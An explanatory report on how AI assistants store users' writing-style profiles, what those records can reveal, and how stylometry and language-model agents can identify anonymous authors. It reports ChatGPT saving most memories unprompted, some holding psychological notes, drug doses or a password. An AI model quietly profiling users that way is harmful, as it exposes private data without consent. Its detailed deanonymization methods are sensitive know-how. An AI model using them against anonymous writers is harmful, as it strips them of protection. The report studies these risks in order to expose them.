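# Privacy and manipulation risks of writing-style profiles stored by AI assistants

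## What a stored style profile is and who can use it

A style profile is any stored record that an AI assistant uses to reproduce, or adapt to, one person's way of writing. To make drafts sound like the user, assistants such as ChatGPT can build a profile from the user's sent emails, documents and changes to drafts (recorded in an edit log, if the assistant keeps one). The same profile could also help a stranger work out who wrote an anonymous text, or write a convincing message in the user's name. Most of what researchers know about these risks comes from work on writing style in general or on chatbot memory. Very few experiments test a commercial product's style profile directly.

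### The ChatGPT writing-style feature

On September 7, 2026, OpenAI announced a writing-style feature for ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out tasks over many steps. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* (Revell, 2026) described the agent at its July launch as a tool for office tasks with plugins for Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint. The writing-style feature goes through a user's Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and SharePoint and picks up phrases, sign-offs and capitalization habits. Someone who writes to colleagues in lower case and closes with "ta, M" should get drafts that do the same.

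Early reports differ on the details. A user had posted the setup screen on X on September 4, and Stuff, a South African technology site, described the feature as still in testing. Another early report, dev.ua's *ChatGPT will be able to mimic the user's style through connected applications*, drew on the security news site BleepingComputer. It described the feature as open to a limited number of testers and connected to Slack, Google Drive, Gmail and Notion, but not SharePoint. OpenAI may have changed the list between the test and the announcement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have no entry for the feature from August 14 to October 30, 2026, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* have none from July 23 to October 26. OpenAI's help page for the product, *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, does not mention the feature either, though it lists Work on web and mobile as available only on eligible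 paid plans.

The setup screen, as Stuff quoted it, offers to "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps". That wording does not make clear whether ChatGPT summarises a person's writing habits once and stores the summary, or looks up their messages each time it drafts. A stored summary could remain after the person disconnects Gmail.

Chatbot drafts tend to have a recognisable style, and a person who wants something else has to rewrite them or describe their own tone, which is surprisingly hard. OpenAI's training material suggests pasting in samples of your writing and asking ChatGPT to summarize your tone and style. The new feature does this without the pasting. It saves a good deal of editing for someone who answers sixty emails a day, and might do the same for someone who works in a second language and has slowly settled on a way of writing that colleagues recognise.

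A stored style profile is different from the "personality" that a user can pick for ChatGPT. OpenAI says a personality guides how the assistant talks to the user. When the user asks for an email draft, ChatGPT matches the tone to the instructions and context, so a user who chose the Friendly personality will not necessarily get a friendly email.

### What the record can hold

A style profile may include preferences that the user stated, such as avoiding exclamation marks, signing as "Dr Osei", or keeping it short. The user typed these and knows they are there. ChatGPT's custom instructions, a settings field for standing requests, can hold these preferences.

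A second layer contains patterns that the system measured or noticed in the user's text, such as an average sentence length of eleven words, "cheers" at the end of eight emails in ten, or no semicolons. The user produced these patterns but probably could not list them.

A profile can also contain traits inferred from the patterns. For example, "lacks confidence" is a judgment about the writer, drawn from a habit such as "apologises before each request", and it may well be wrong. An assistant can imitate the habit without that judgment, but a language model asked to summarize a person's style can easily put both in one sentence. Words like "direct" or "warm" partly describe the writing and partly the writer. Inferred traits are also what a user would most want to see and correct.

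It is not known whether OpenAI's feature stores such traits. The closest evidence is about ChatGPT's general memory, which is not a record of style. OpenAI says this memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that researchers examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries and found that the chatbot had initiated most of them. According to figures Werdmuller (2026) quotes in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, from what appears to be the same study, the chatbot created 96 percent of the memories on its own initiative, 28 percent contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 percent contained psychological insights about the user.

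OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. This is partly compatible with the study's findings, because European law counts even a name or an employer as personal data, a far broader category than health. The 52 percent is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, since many people would consider a note on their psychology sensitive. A system that writes such notes unprompted from chats could presumably write them from a mailbox too, but the study did not test that.

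### Measuring style, and guessing from it

Stylometry measures features of writing style such as word frequencies, punctuation and sentence length. Suppose two colleagues have each written 1,000 words of email. The first used "just" nine times and never used "however", while the second used "just" once and "however" four times. An unsigned 500-word complaint that contains five uses of "just" and no "however" looks more like the first colleague's writing. One pair of words proves very little, because topic and mood affect how often people use them, so stylometry combines many weak signals. Small common words are useful because writers choose them with little attention.

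Attribute inference means guessing a trait that the writer did not state, such as age, first language or health. A person who writes "please send report before meeting" has dropped two articles, which suggests a first language without articles, perhaps Polish or Russian. Content could suggest Polish more directly, for example if the writer mentions phoning their mother in Kraków. Style and content are different kinds of evidence, though people often confuse them. Restoring the missing articles would remove the first clue but not the second.

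Researchers judge any such method by its precision, the share of claimed matches that are right, and its recall, the share of true matches that it finds. Suppose a company's employees have secretly written 100 of the reviews on a website. A program names an employee as the author of 50 reviews and is right about 45 of them. Its precision is 45/50, or 90 percent, and its recall is 45/100, or 45 percent.

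Precision also depends heavily on how many people are under suspicion. Take a tool that flags the true author of a leaked memo 90 percent of the time and flags any innocent person 1 percent of the time. In a firm of 200 people, one of whom wrote the memo, it will flag on average 0.9 guilty people and about 2 innocent ones, so roughly 31 percent of its accusations are right:

0.9 / (0.9 + 199 × 0.01) ≈ 0.31

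In a firm of 20,000, the same tool flags about 200 innocent people. Less than half a percent of its flags are correct, although its recall is 90 percent in both firms. An accuracy figure for identifying writers therefore means little unless the size of the pool is also known.

### Why style is unlike a password

Writing style is harder to change after a breach than a password, and harder to withhold from a chatbot than a fact such as a home address. It shows in everything a person writes, signed or not, and it rests on habits that most people have never noticed in themselves. People may know that they overuse dashes, but they are unlikely to know how often they write "which" where a colleague would write "that", or what a stranger might conclude from it.

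The same person writes differently to a boss and to a sister. Anyone can also disguise their style for a paragraph or two, but keeping up the disguise for years, across email, chat and documents, is much harder.

Anyone with 200 of a person's emails can measure their style without help from OpenAI. A stored profile differs mainly in combining writing from different places. The assistant may draw on a person's email, documents and Slack messages, which few correspondents see together. The profile belongs to a named account, so nobody has to establish whose style it is, and a model can write from it straight away. If it includes an edit log or inferred traits, it also contains material that never appeared in any message the person sent.

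### Who can reach a profile

The provider holds the record and can read it. OpenAI needs it to run the feature and might also want it for training. If a user leaves on the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models, though it says it does not train on content from its Team and Enterprise plans. For connected apps, OpenAI says that eligible information from Gmail or Google Drive may help personalize ChatGPT when Memory is on, within limits specific to Google data, and that some sources and app calls prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories. It is unclear which of these rules would apply to a writing style that is learned from app content but works like a memory.

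An employer's administrator can get an employee's conversations more easily than a style profile. Organizations on the Enterprise plan can retrieve logs of their members' conversations through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, including chats that an employee has locked behind a PIN. The logs would also include drafts written in the employee's voice. The release notes do not list a style record in the logs. An employer might want a style record to identify who leaked a memo or wrote a harsh comment in an anonymous staff survey, but it could measure style from the company email and Slack it already runs.

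A stored style profile could also reflect private writing. Since late August 2026, users on supported plans, including Enterprise, have been able to connect several Google accounts at once, which OpenAI presents as a way to use personal and work accounts in the same conversation. If the style feature draws on every connected account, a work profile could contain writing habits from personal email.

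Connected apps mostly supply data to the assistant. Gmail and Slack already hold the messages they pass to ChatGPT, and they receive any drafts the user sends through them, so they have access to the user's text rather than the profile. The maker of another writing tool might well want the profile itself, so that it could offer the same voice. A product that uses "Sign in with ChatGPT" receives the user's name, email address and profile picture. OpenAI says that signing in does not share conversations or memory, and that the user must approve any further access separately.

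People who receive the assistant's messages see only text produced with the profile. They may want to judge the sender's character, collect samples to imitate, or find out whether a human wrote the message. ChatGPT Work can start a task when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives, so an outsider who writes to the user may set off a draft, although actions that need the user's approval wait for it. According to OpenAI, colleagues with whom a user shares a scheduled task get the task's written instructions but not the user's saved memories or custom instructions. If the user typed "no capitals, sign off as Dee" into the task's instructions, those colleagues can see a small part of the profile.

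A thief who breaks into the provider's systems might copy the profile. Someone who takes over a single account may be able to learn what it contains by asking the assistant, since OpenAI tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. An intruder can also use the profile without seeing it, by telling the assistant to write to the victim's colleagues.

A court could order a provider to hand over a stored profile, if the provider has kept it and the order covers it. One side in a lawsuit might want the profile as evidence that a person wrote an unsigned message, while the other might want it to show that the assistant could have written the message instead. A company that buys the provider would also acquire the stored profiles, unless the terms of the sale or the law prevented it. The buyer might be an advertising business that plans to use the profiles in ways users didn't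 consider when they connected their inboxes to get better drafts.

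## How assistants learn a person's style from samples and edits

Researchers have built systems that learn a person's style from finished writing and others that learn it from corrections to drafts. Most tests used simulated users with invented preferences, so they show that the learning works but give much less evidence of how well it captures a real person's style.

In an invented example, an office worker named Nora asks an assistant to write to a colleague, Tom, about some late figures. The assistant drafts: "Sorry to chase you again. The March figures haven't arrived, and while I know you're busy, I need them by noon on Thursday." Nora sends: "The March figures haven't arrived, and whilst I know you're busy, could I have them by noon on Thursday?" She has deleted an apology, changed "while" to "whilst" and softened a demand into a question.

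A language model that compares the two versions might add this to Nora's profile: "Uses British wording, makes requests indirectly and does not apologise for following up." Each point fits the edits, but Nora may have removed the apology only to correct a mistake, since "again" would be false if this was her first reminder.

### Learning from corrections

The method behind this example comes from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They described a general procedure, PRELUDE, in which an assistant works out a user's unstated preferences from past edits. They also built a working version, CIPHER, which goes through these steps:

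1. Nora sets a task. CIPHER converts the text of the task into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together, and finds the past tasks closest to it. The researchers tried using one past task and using five.
2. CIPHER takes the preferences stored with those tasks and, if there are several, asks the language model to merge them into one description. On Nora's first task there is nothing to find.
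3. The assistant writes a draft from the task and the description.
4. Nora edits the draft, and CIPHER measures how much she changed.
5. If she changed very little, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. Otherwise it asks the language model what preference would explain her changes.
6. CIPHER stores the preference with the task's embedding, ready for the next similar task.

The aim is to reduce the total editing over all T tasks:

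total cost = Δ(y₁, y₁′) + Δ(y₂, y₂′) + … + Δ(y_T, y_T′)

Here y₁ is the first draft, y₁′ is the version the user keeps, and Δ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. CIPHER counts these in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Counted in whole words and ignoring punctuation, Nora's edits total 8, with five deletions for the apology, one replacement for "whilst" and two changes for the request. The apology accounts for most of that total, though "whilst" is probably the better clue to who wrote the email. If "whilst" had been her only change, CIPHER might have treated the draft as good enough and recorded nothing new.

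Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summary tasks and 200 email tasks, using GPT-4 to simulate the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as a short, informal, conversational style with no closing for emails to a friend. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails.

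The researchers also tried learning a single preference for all types of document. On summaries, this led to more editing than learning nothing, presumably because the assistant kept applying a preference that suited another kind of text. A useful profile of Nora would therefore need to record how she writes to Tom separately from how she writes to her sister, which would make it more revealing.

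CIPHER's descriptions were often wrong even when its drafts improved. On emails, the version that saved the most editing produced a description closest to the right hidden preference only 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The measure was a crude automatic comparison of wording, but the result matters to anyone who reads a profile to learn about its owner, because a description can help with drafting without describing the person accurately.

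These tests did not involve any real person's own writing style. Three people edited some of CIPHER's summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers had given them.

### Learning from finished writing

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on edits, because a draft influences what the user ends up writing, and once the user accepts a draft, nothing prompts the system to improve. The paper's method, PROSE, learns from text the user wrote independently.

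PROSE has the language model do a task that the user has already done, such as writing an email from the same notes. The model compares its attempt with the user's text, revises its description of the user's preferences, and tries again, for up to five rounds. PROSE then breaks the resulting descriptions into separate claims. The model scores each claim from −2 to 2 on how strongly each of the user's earlier texts supports it, and PROSE drops claims with a low average score.

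This check, which CIPHER lacks, could have caught the mistake about Nora's apology. Suppose her profile contains the claim "does not apologise", and it scores −2, −2 and 1 against three of her older emails. The average is −1, below the cutoff of 0.5 that the researchers used with GPT-4o, so PROSE would delete the claim.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared the methods on a scale where 0 is an assistant that has no information about the user and 100 is one that is given the user's true preferences. Averaged over four language models, PROSE scored about 73 and CIPHER about 40. Much of that 33-point gain came from better prompts. A version that worked like CIPHER but used PROSE's prompts scored within 12 points of the full system, and checking claims against earlier writing added less than two points.

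Putting the user's past texts into the prompt scored about 84, higher than either method. Using the texts and description together scored about 88. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, the description alone scored slightly higher than the texts alone, so a description may become a better substitute as models improve. For now, a developer who cares only about the quality of drafts has a reason to keep both. PROSE already keeps both because it needs the old texts to check new claims.

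GPT-4o simulated the users in this study as well, following instructions such as "be sharply critical" or "write in the style of a tweet". These traits are much easier to detect than a habit of writing "just" nine times in a thousand words.

### Five ways to store a style

A developer can store what the assistant has learned in several forms, which differ in how much of the user's text they keep and how much control they allow. Many systems combine these forms.

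| Form of storage | What original text survives? | Can the user read it? | Can the user delete one item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw samples, retrieved for each draft | All of it | Yes | Yes, if the assistant deletes its own copy too |
| Written description | Often none, but it may quote phrases | Yes, if the provider shows it | Yes, one sentence at a time |
| Embedding | No readable text | No | Yes, if each text has its own embedding; an average needs recalculating |
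| Adapter | No readable text | No | Only by retraining without it, in most cases |
| Edit log | The draft and the final version, including deleted words | Yes, if the provider shows it | Yes, but preferences drawn from it may remain |

In principle, a written description gives the user the most control. Gao and colleagues chose it partly because the user can read and correct a preference. But a product may display only part of what it uses. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes, users can review a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary "may not include everything ChatGPT can remember or reference".

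A description can stay in a profile after the user deletes the writing it came from. Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that ChatGPT's general memory can already keep a memory after the conversation it came from is deleted. Similarly, if Nora deletes her email to Tom, "makes requests indirectly" may stay in her profile. If twenty other emails support that description by then, it is hard to say whether it should be deleted too.

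Embeddings can represent tasks, texts or writers. CIPHER stores embeddings of tasks instead of the original text to save space. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) discusses TinyStyler, a system that uses embeddings of writers to rewrite text in a chosen person's style. A user who opened a file of embeddings would see only numbers and wouldn't know what to correct, though software may be able to recover some of the original text from them.

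An adapter is a small set of extra model weights that a developer trains for one user and adds to a shared model. Chakravorty used adapters to build InMyStyle, which rewrites AI-edited paragraphs towards the user's own style. The data came from about 36 scientific papers that one person had written or co-written, which yielded 487 usable paragraphs. Three small language models each rewrote every paragraph in typical machine prose, producing 1,461 pairs. Chakravorty trained adapters on 1,242 of these pairs to turn the machine version back into the original, and kept the rest for testing.

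InMyStyle uses a common technique called LoRA, which leaves the shared model's weights W alone and adds a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers that training adjusts, r is their width, and α controls how strongly they affect the model. InMyStyle used a width of 8. At that width, for a table W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B and A together contain 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. The adapter is therefore small enough to store a separate one for each person.

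The rewrites sounded less like a machine. Five chatbots rated them 5.3 on a scale from 0 (human) to 10 (AI), compared with 6.9 for the machine versions and 3.5 for the author's own paragraphs. But the rewrites were hardly any closer to the author's style. A classifier trained to tell the author's paragraphs from machine versions gave them a 51 to 53 percent chance of being the author's, and a separate measure of style barely changed.

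The second measure could have missed real changes because, as Chakravorty explains, paragraph length outweighed features such as comma use. The study also covered only one author, whose co-authors and reviewers had shaped some of the text. It is therefore weak evidence that this adapter learned little personal style, and it doesn't show that a larger adapter trained on ten years of email would also learn little.

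Deleting one paragraph from an InMyStyle adapter would mean removing its pairs from the training data and retraining the adapter from scratch. Training took between ten minutes and a little over an hour on a laptop, depending on model size. That is practical for one person, but retraining an adapter whenever someone deleted an email would be expensive for a provider with millions of users.

### What an edit log adds

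Nora's finished email shows that she writes "whilst" and asks politely. It contains no apology, but one email without an apology is almost no evidence about her preferences. The edit log is much stronger evidence because it shows that she saw an apology and removed it.

The deleted words in this case were the assistant's, but when people revise their own drafts, a log can capture what they decided not to say. Nora might type "You've ignored me twice now" and delete it before sending. Tom would never see the sentence, but a detailed log would contain it, and anyone who obtained the log could learn how she felt about him. CIPHER would not capture this deletion because it compares only the assistant's draft with the final version. To keep such deletions, a system has to save intermediate versions or record typing as it happens.

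Some logs could also include the times of edits, which might show that Nora wrote to Tom at 11:40 at night, or that she spent six minutes on one sentence to her manager and ten seconds on the next. PRELUDE uses no timing information apart from the order of the tasks.

### What Computer History records

Computer History, a feature of ChatGPT's macOS app, comes closer to recording the act of writing. OpenAI introduced it to business customers on August 13, 2026, to bring context from selected apps and websites into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI says it records "interaction events" but not screenshots, sound or private browsing. It is off by default, and users can choose which apps it covers, pause it, and inspect or delete items in its timeline.

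Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, lists the events the feature records: clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, switches between apps, and information that macOS makes available to accessibility tools. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* adds that the feature can read text as the user types it into a field, though not masked passwords. It cites a test in which two hours of ordinary computer use produced around 3,500 events.

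ChatGPT keeps these event files on the user's Mac for up to 48 hours. OpenAI's servers turn them into written summaries, which the app keeps on the Mac as plain text until the user deletes them. Tarre reports that OpenAI does not keep the events after processing unless the law requires it, and does not train on them. When ChatGPT later uses a summary in a conversation, it may also send relevant events, and OpenAI may train on that conversation if the user's settings allow it.

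The summaries seem to contain much less about wording than the events do. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* reproduces part of an entry covering ten minutes of work on an article. It identifies the file and the section the writer was refining, and mentions a brief exchange of messages with a colleague. The published part quotes no deleted sentences. An entry for Nora might record that she revised an email to Tom about the March figures, while "You've ignored me twice now" might exist only in the event files, for two days at most.

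The summaries preserve timing information, since each entry has a time and ChatGPT makes a new entry roughly every ten minutes. An earlier OpenAI feature, which worked from screenshots, also processed timing information. OpenAI's *Chronicle* lists it, along with text extracted from the screen, among the data that the feature could use to write memories.

OpenAI presents Computer History as a record of what people were working on, and there is no evidence that ChatGPT's writing-style feature uses it. But the events it records could serve as an edit log far more detailed than CIPHER needs.

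### What real memories contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the figures the press reported on 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's general memory. Eighty people used their rights under European data-protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records and donated them to research. The records of 65 contained memories.

The study found that 52 percent of memories hold psychological information. In 73 percent of those memories, the information included a "desire", a category broad enough to cover ordinary preferences and goals, and which might include "Prefers short paragraphs". The 52 percent figure is therefore less alarming than it sounds, but some memories were plainly sensitive, such as a note that a user feared failure when making career decisions.

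The estimate that ChatGPT saved 96 percent of memories without a request may be slightly too high. Dash and colleagues detected requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "store". The terms they list are English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed requests in other languages. Garimella found a similar pattern in a larger collection, where only 0.6 percent of memories showed signs of a request.

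When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare memories with each user's history, it judged 77 percent to be direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had said and another 14 percent to be logical inferences. The remaining 9 percent had little or no support. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but it generalises from one request, just as "does not apologise" generalises from a single deleted apology.

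Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 ChatGPT users, and describes the work as a first pass that needs more checking. About 65 percent of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person works, such as "User wants concise replies, preferably with bullet points."

That looks like an entry from a style profile, but it describes how the user wants ChatGPT to write to them. Someone who wants bullet points from a chatbot may still write long letters to friends. Neither study measured how often ChatGPT's memories describe a user's own writing, so they show what a system tends to save when it selects memories on its own, but offer only indirect evidence of what it would save about style.

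A written description can also preserve details from the original text. Some memories in Garimella's collection contained exact drug names and doses, and one contained the username and password for a student's database. A model that summarizes Nora's emails could likewise copy a distinctive phrase, perhaps with the name of the client it referred to.

About 6 percent of the memories identified people other than the user, including children, partners and colleagues. A style profile could also identify other people. If Nora's profile noted that she is "more careful when writing to Tom", it would contain information about Tom, who has never used the assistant and has no way of knowing the note exists.

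## Identifying a person from writing style

Authorship attribution is the task of choosing the likely author of a text from a set of candidates. An employer might use it to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint about managers in a staff survey. Linking the complaint to a named person deanonymizes it. Authorship verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. Both tasks need reference samples, which are texts of known authorship to compare with the unknown one.

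Success depends heavily on having samples of the person's writing. The newest language models can name some prolific writers from a single unpublished page because the models were trained on so much of those writers' work. They mostly fail with people who have published little. A store of style profiles could make up for the missing samples, though researchers have tested this only with substitutes, such as databases of news articles.

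### Counting common words

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed Delta, which measures how differently two texts use very common words. It works in three steps:

1. Take the most common words in a large collection of comparable writing. For each word, calculate the average frequency, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which shows how far writers typically stray from that average.
2. Convert each frequency f, in the unknown text and in each candidate's samples, into a z-score: z = (f − μ)/σ. A z-score of 2 means two standard deviations above average.
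3. For each candidate, take the absolute difference between the two z-scores for every word, and average the differences. The candidate with the lowest average is the best match.

For n words, the formula is:

Δ = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) / n

where z belongs to the unknown text and z′ to the candidate. Suppose the employer suspects Nora and Tom, and counts three words in the comment and in their emails. These invented figures are uses per 1,000 words:

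| Word | Staff average (standard deviation) | Comment | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 (8) | 42, z = −1.0 | 54, z = 0.5 | 46, z = −0.5 |
| but | 5 (2) | 8, z = 1.5 | 7, z = 1.0 | 4, z = −0.5 |
| just | 3 (2) | 7, z = 2.0 | 6, z = 1.5 | 2, z = −0.5 |

Δ(Nora) = (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83

Δ(Tom) = (0.5 + 2.0 + 2.5)/3 ≈ 1.67

Nora is the closer match by z-score, which puts all three words on the same scale. Tom would have been closer by raw frequency, because "the" is so common that it outweighs the other two words. His figures differ from the comment's by a total of 13, and Nora's differ by 14.

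A real analysis would use a hundred words or more. Even then, Delta always produces a closest candidate, so if a third colleague wrote the comment, this comparison would still point to Nora. A profile that stored only the figures in her column would also be enough to make the comparison, without any of her emails.

### Embeddings and language models

Delta depends on a person deciding what to count. A neural network can instead learn which features separate writers, and turn each text into an embedding that reflects its style. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, trained such a network on pairs of documents by the same author, using this measure of error:

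loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, c)/τ) ]

Here q is one document and p is another by the same author. The function s measures how similar two embeddings are, and the sum runs over p and a batch of documents by other people. The setting τ controls how much weight the loss gives to the other people's documents that are most similar to q. The loss falls as the network places p closer to q relative to the other documents.

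A network trained this way could easily match documents by topic instead of style, since each person tends to write about the same subjects. Agarwal and colleagues therefore kept only each author's two least similar documents, and dropped the author if even those were too close in subject. That left 395,118 documents by 197,559 authors. A second, slower model then processes the unknown text together with each shortlisted document and reorders the list.

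Agarwal and colleagues tested their system on writing collected for HIATUS, a US intelligence research program on authorship. In one example, the system had to match instructions for making a curtain tie-back to the same person's news report on the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria, rather than to someone else's instructions for making a rug. It searched texts by tens of thousands of authors. The system placed a text by the right author in its top eight results more often than the best earlier system did, by 22 percentage points for long documents and 34 for medium-length ones. Because both topic and genre changed between an author's texts, this is unusually good evidence that style itself can identify people.

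A language model can also compare texts directly, without special training, if the prompt contains the unknown text and some information about each candidate. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of information using blog posts by ten people, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The best score from three small open models was 12 percent with only a label for each blogger, 33 percent with a model-written description of each blogger's style, and 43 percent with one writing sample per blogger. Comparing style embeddings mathematically, without a language model, scored 37 percent, or 57 percent after the researchers had tried several ways of narrowing the list of candidates.

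These are the best results from many combinations of prompts and settings, tested on only 30 posts. The results for the sample and the description differ by three posts, so a larger test could easily change the ranking. Still, a small model given a description of about 100 tokens, drawn from a single post, identified the right blogger three times as often as chance. This is probably the closest published test of the kind of written description that assistants store. Stronger models may do much better. Habib and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, given one sample per author, scored 84 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while GPT-3.5 scored 31 percent.

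### What a database of samples adds

An attacker who has an anonymous article and no suspects must find candidate authors before comparing writing styles. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent on GPT-4.1 that attempts both steps for news articles. It infers the article's topic, date and likely origin, lists possible authors, compares the article with their writing, and reports which features pointed to the author. It can also use that report to rewrite the article.

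Stylometry-Assisted LLM Analysis (SALA) is a method for estimating how likely it is that two texts share an author. Software measures features such as the number of different words, average sentence length, punctuation and readability. A language model then rates the tone, briefly summarizes the style, and combines these results with the measurements to make the estimate.

Zhang and Zhang first checked, on 1,000 articles, how often the true author made it onto the list:

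| Where the agent searched | List of 20 names | List of 50 names | List of 100 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web | 1.2% | 9.8% | 21.1% |
| A database of samples | 78.1% | 89.5% | 93.1% |

The database held other articles from the same news collections, with some authors deliberately left out. That made the search much easier than it would be in real life. The agent also searched the database by keyword and by general similarity of text, so a reporter who always covers baseball would be easy to find by subject. The jump from 1.2 to 78.1 percent measures how much it helps to have samples, rather than how distinctive anyone's style is.

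The comparison step gives more evidence about style. In a targeted attack, the agent looked for articles by one known reporter in a set that was half that reporter's work. Random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5. SALA scored 0.645 with ten samples found on the web and 0.827 with 500 from the database, although most of the improvement came from the first 300. Without the measured features, the language model scored only 0.681 with the same 500 samples. SALA's score fell to 0.595 when the agent had to tell three reporters apart, and to 0.363 with ten.

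With three targets, vocabulary measures alone identified reporters much better (0.524) than the language model's summary of each reporter's style (0.188). A phrase such as "formal, with dry humour" fits many reporters. A style profile made of counts may therefore identify its owner better than one made of adjectives, at least in news writing, where editors and house rules smooth out many individual habits.

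When the agent had no list of candidate authors, it never found the right one using web search. With the database, its first guess was right for 7.8 percent of articles, and the right author was among its top three guesses for 15.6 percent. These rates are low for anyone trying to identify a particular journalist.

An AI provider that keeps style profiles has in effect already built such a database. Zhang and Zhang merged each author's articles into a single set of averaged features, which is close to a style profile, and a provider's profiles would also be attached to named accounts. A stranger searching the web would not find Nora's emails, because she has never published them. Someone who obtained the provider's profiles would have the reference samples that the stranger lacks.

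### When the content gives people away

A more successful attack relies mainly on what people reveal about their lives. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and handles, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67 percent) and named the wrong person for 25, so its precision was 90 percent. For the rest it mostly gave no answer. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

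To search larger pools, the researchers built a pipeline with four stages. Extract uses a language model to summarize the identifying details in each account's posts. Search compares embeddings of those summaries to find the nearest candidates, and Reason uses a stronger model to examine the shortlist and pick one person or nobody. Calibrate then gives each match a confidence score, so the attacker can act on only the surest ones.

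Lermen and colleagues ran the pipeline on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 percent precision, it found 45.1 percent of the true matches, compared with 4.4 percent for search alone and 0.1 percent for an older technique first used to match film ratings.

The extracted details can include writing style, but Lermen and colleagues describe the meaning of the posts as their main signal. Style can hardly have helped in the LinkedIn test, since the LinkedIn data consisted of facts such as jobs and schools. A forum user who mentions a doctorate from Leeds and a start-up in Lisbon is easy to find whatever their writing style. The people in this test had also linked their accounts openly, so they had probably revealed more than someone trying to hide would.

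The result still matters for style profiles because an assistant may hold both kinds of evidence about the same person. Its general memory can contain the person's job, city and start-up, while the profile describes how they use commas.

### Writers the model already knows

An attacker needs no database to identify some writers, because a language model has learned from their published work. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who wrote it. The model named Piper, as she describes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument). ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers.

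Piper had memory switched off, and got the same answer on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's programming interface. Claude also identified Piper from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. The essay described competitive debating, which Piper thought might have been a clue. The models' explanations were often nonsense, and such explanations don't show whether the model used style or content. For example, Claude said that effective altruists famously love the film in the review.

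Several other writers got similar results. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel and from parts of a eulogy. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), the journalist Tom Chivers succeeded with part of a 2019 book, which is weaker evidence because the model may have seen the book in training. Järviniemi, in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, got a correct answer about half the time from short messages translated from Finnish. Translation must have removed much of the original wording, but the messages discussed this kind of experiment, which few Finns write about, so the topic may have been a clue. When Claude was given a list of about 20 names, the task was trivial for it.

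Models also fail to identify some writers. Claude could not name Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. Given one friend's chat messages, it guessed other members of the same circle, including Piper. Three models recognised another blogger's new paragraphs, but four college application drafts the blogger wrote in 2003 produced no match. Opus 4.7 had recognised someone with a very small online presence, whose follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that Opus 4.8 refused more often and never guessed correctly. A reader of The Argument found that Claude was drawing its guesses from a list of favourite writers in the reader's saved preferences, so information an assistant stores about its user can distort such tests.

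All of these people chose their own texts and tried a handful at most. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on far more texts, all either private or too recent to have been in the training data. The biggest set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The models saw one review at a time, with no web access, writing samples or list of names. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49 percent, Gemini 4 Argon in 38 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol in 22 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, did so in 5 percent.

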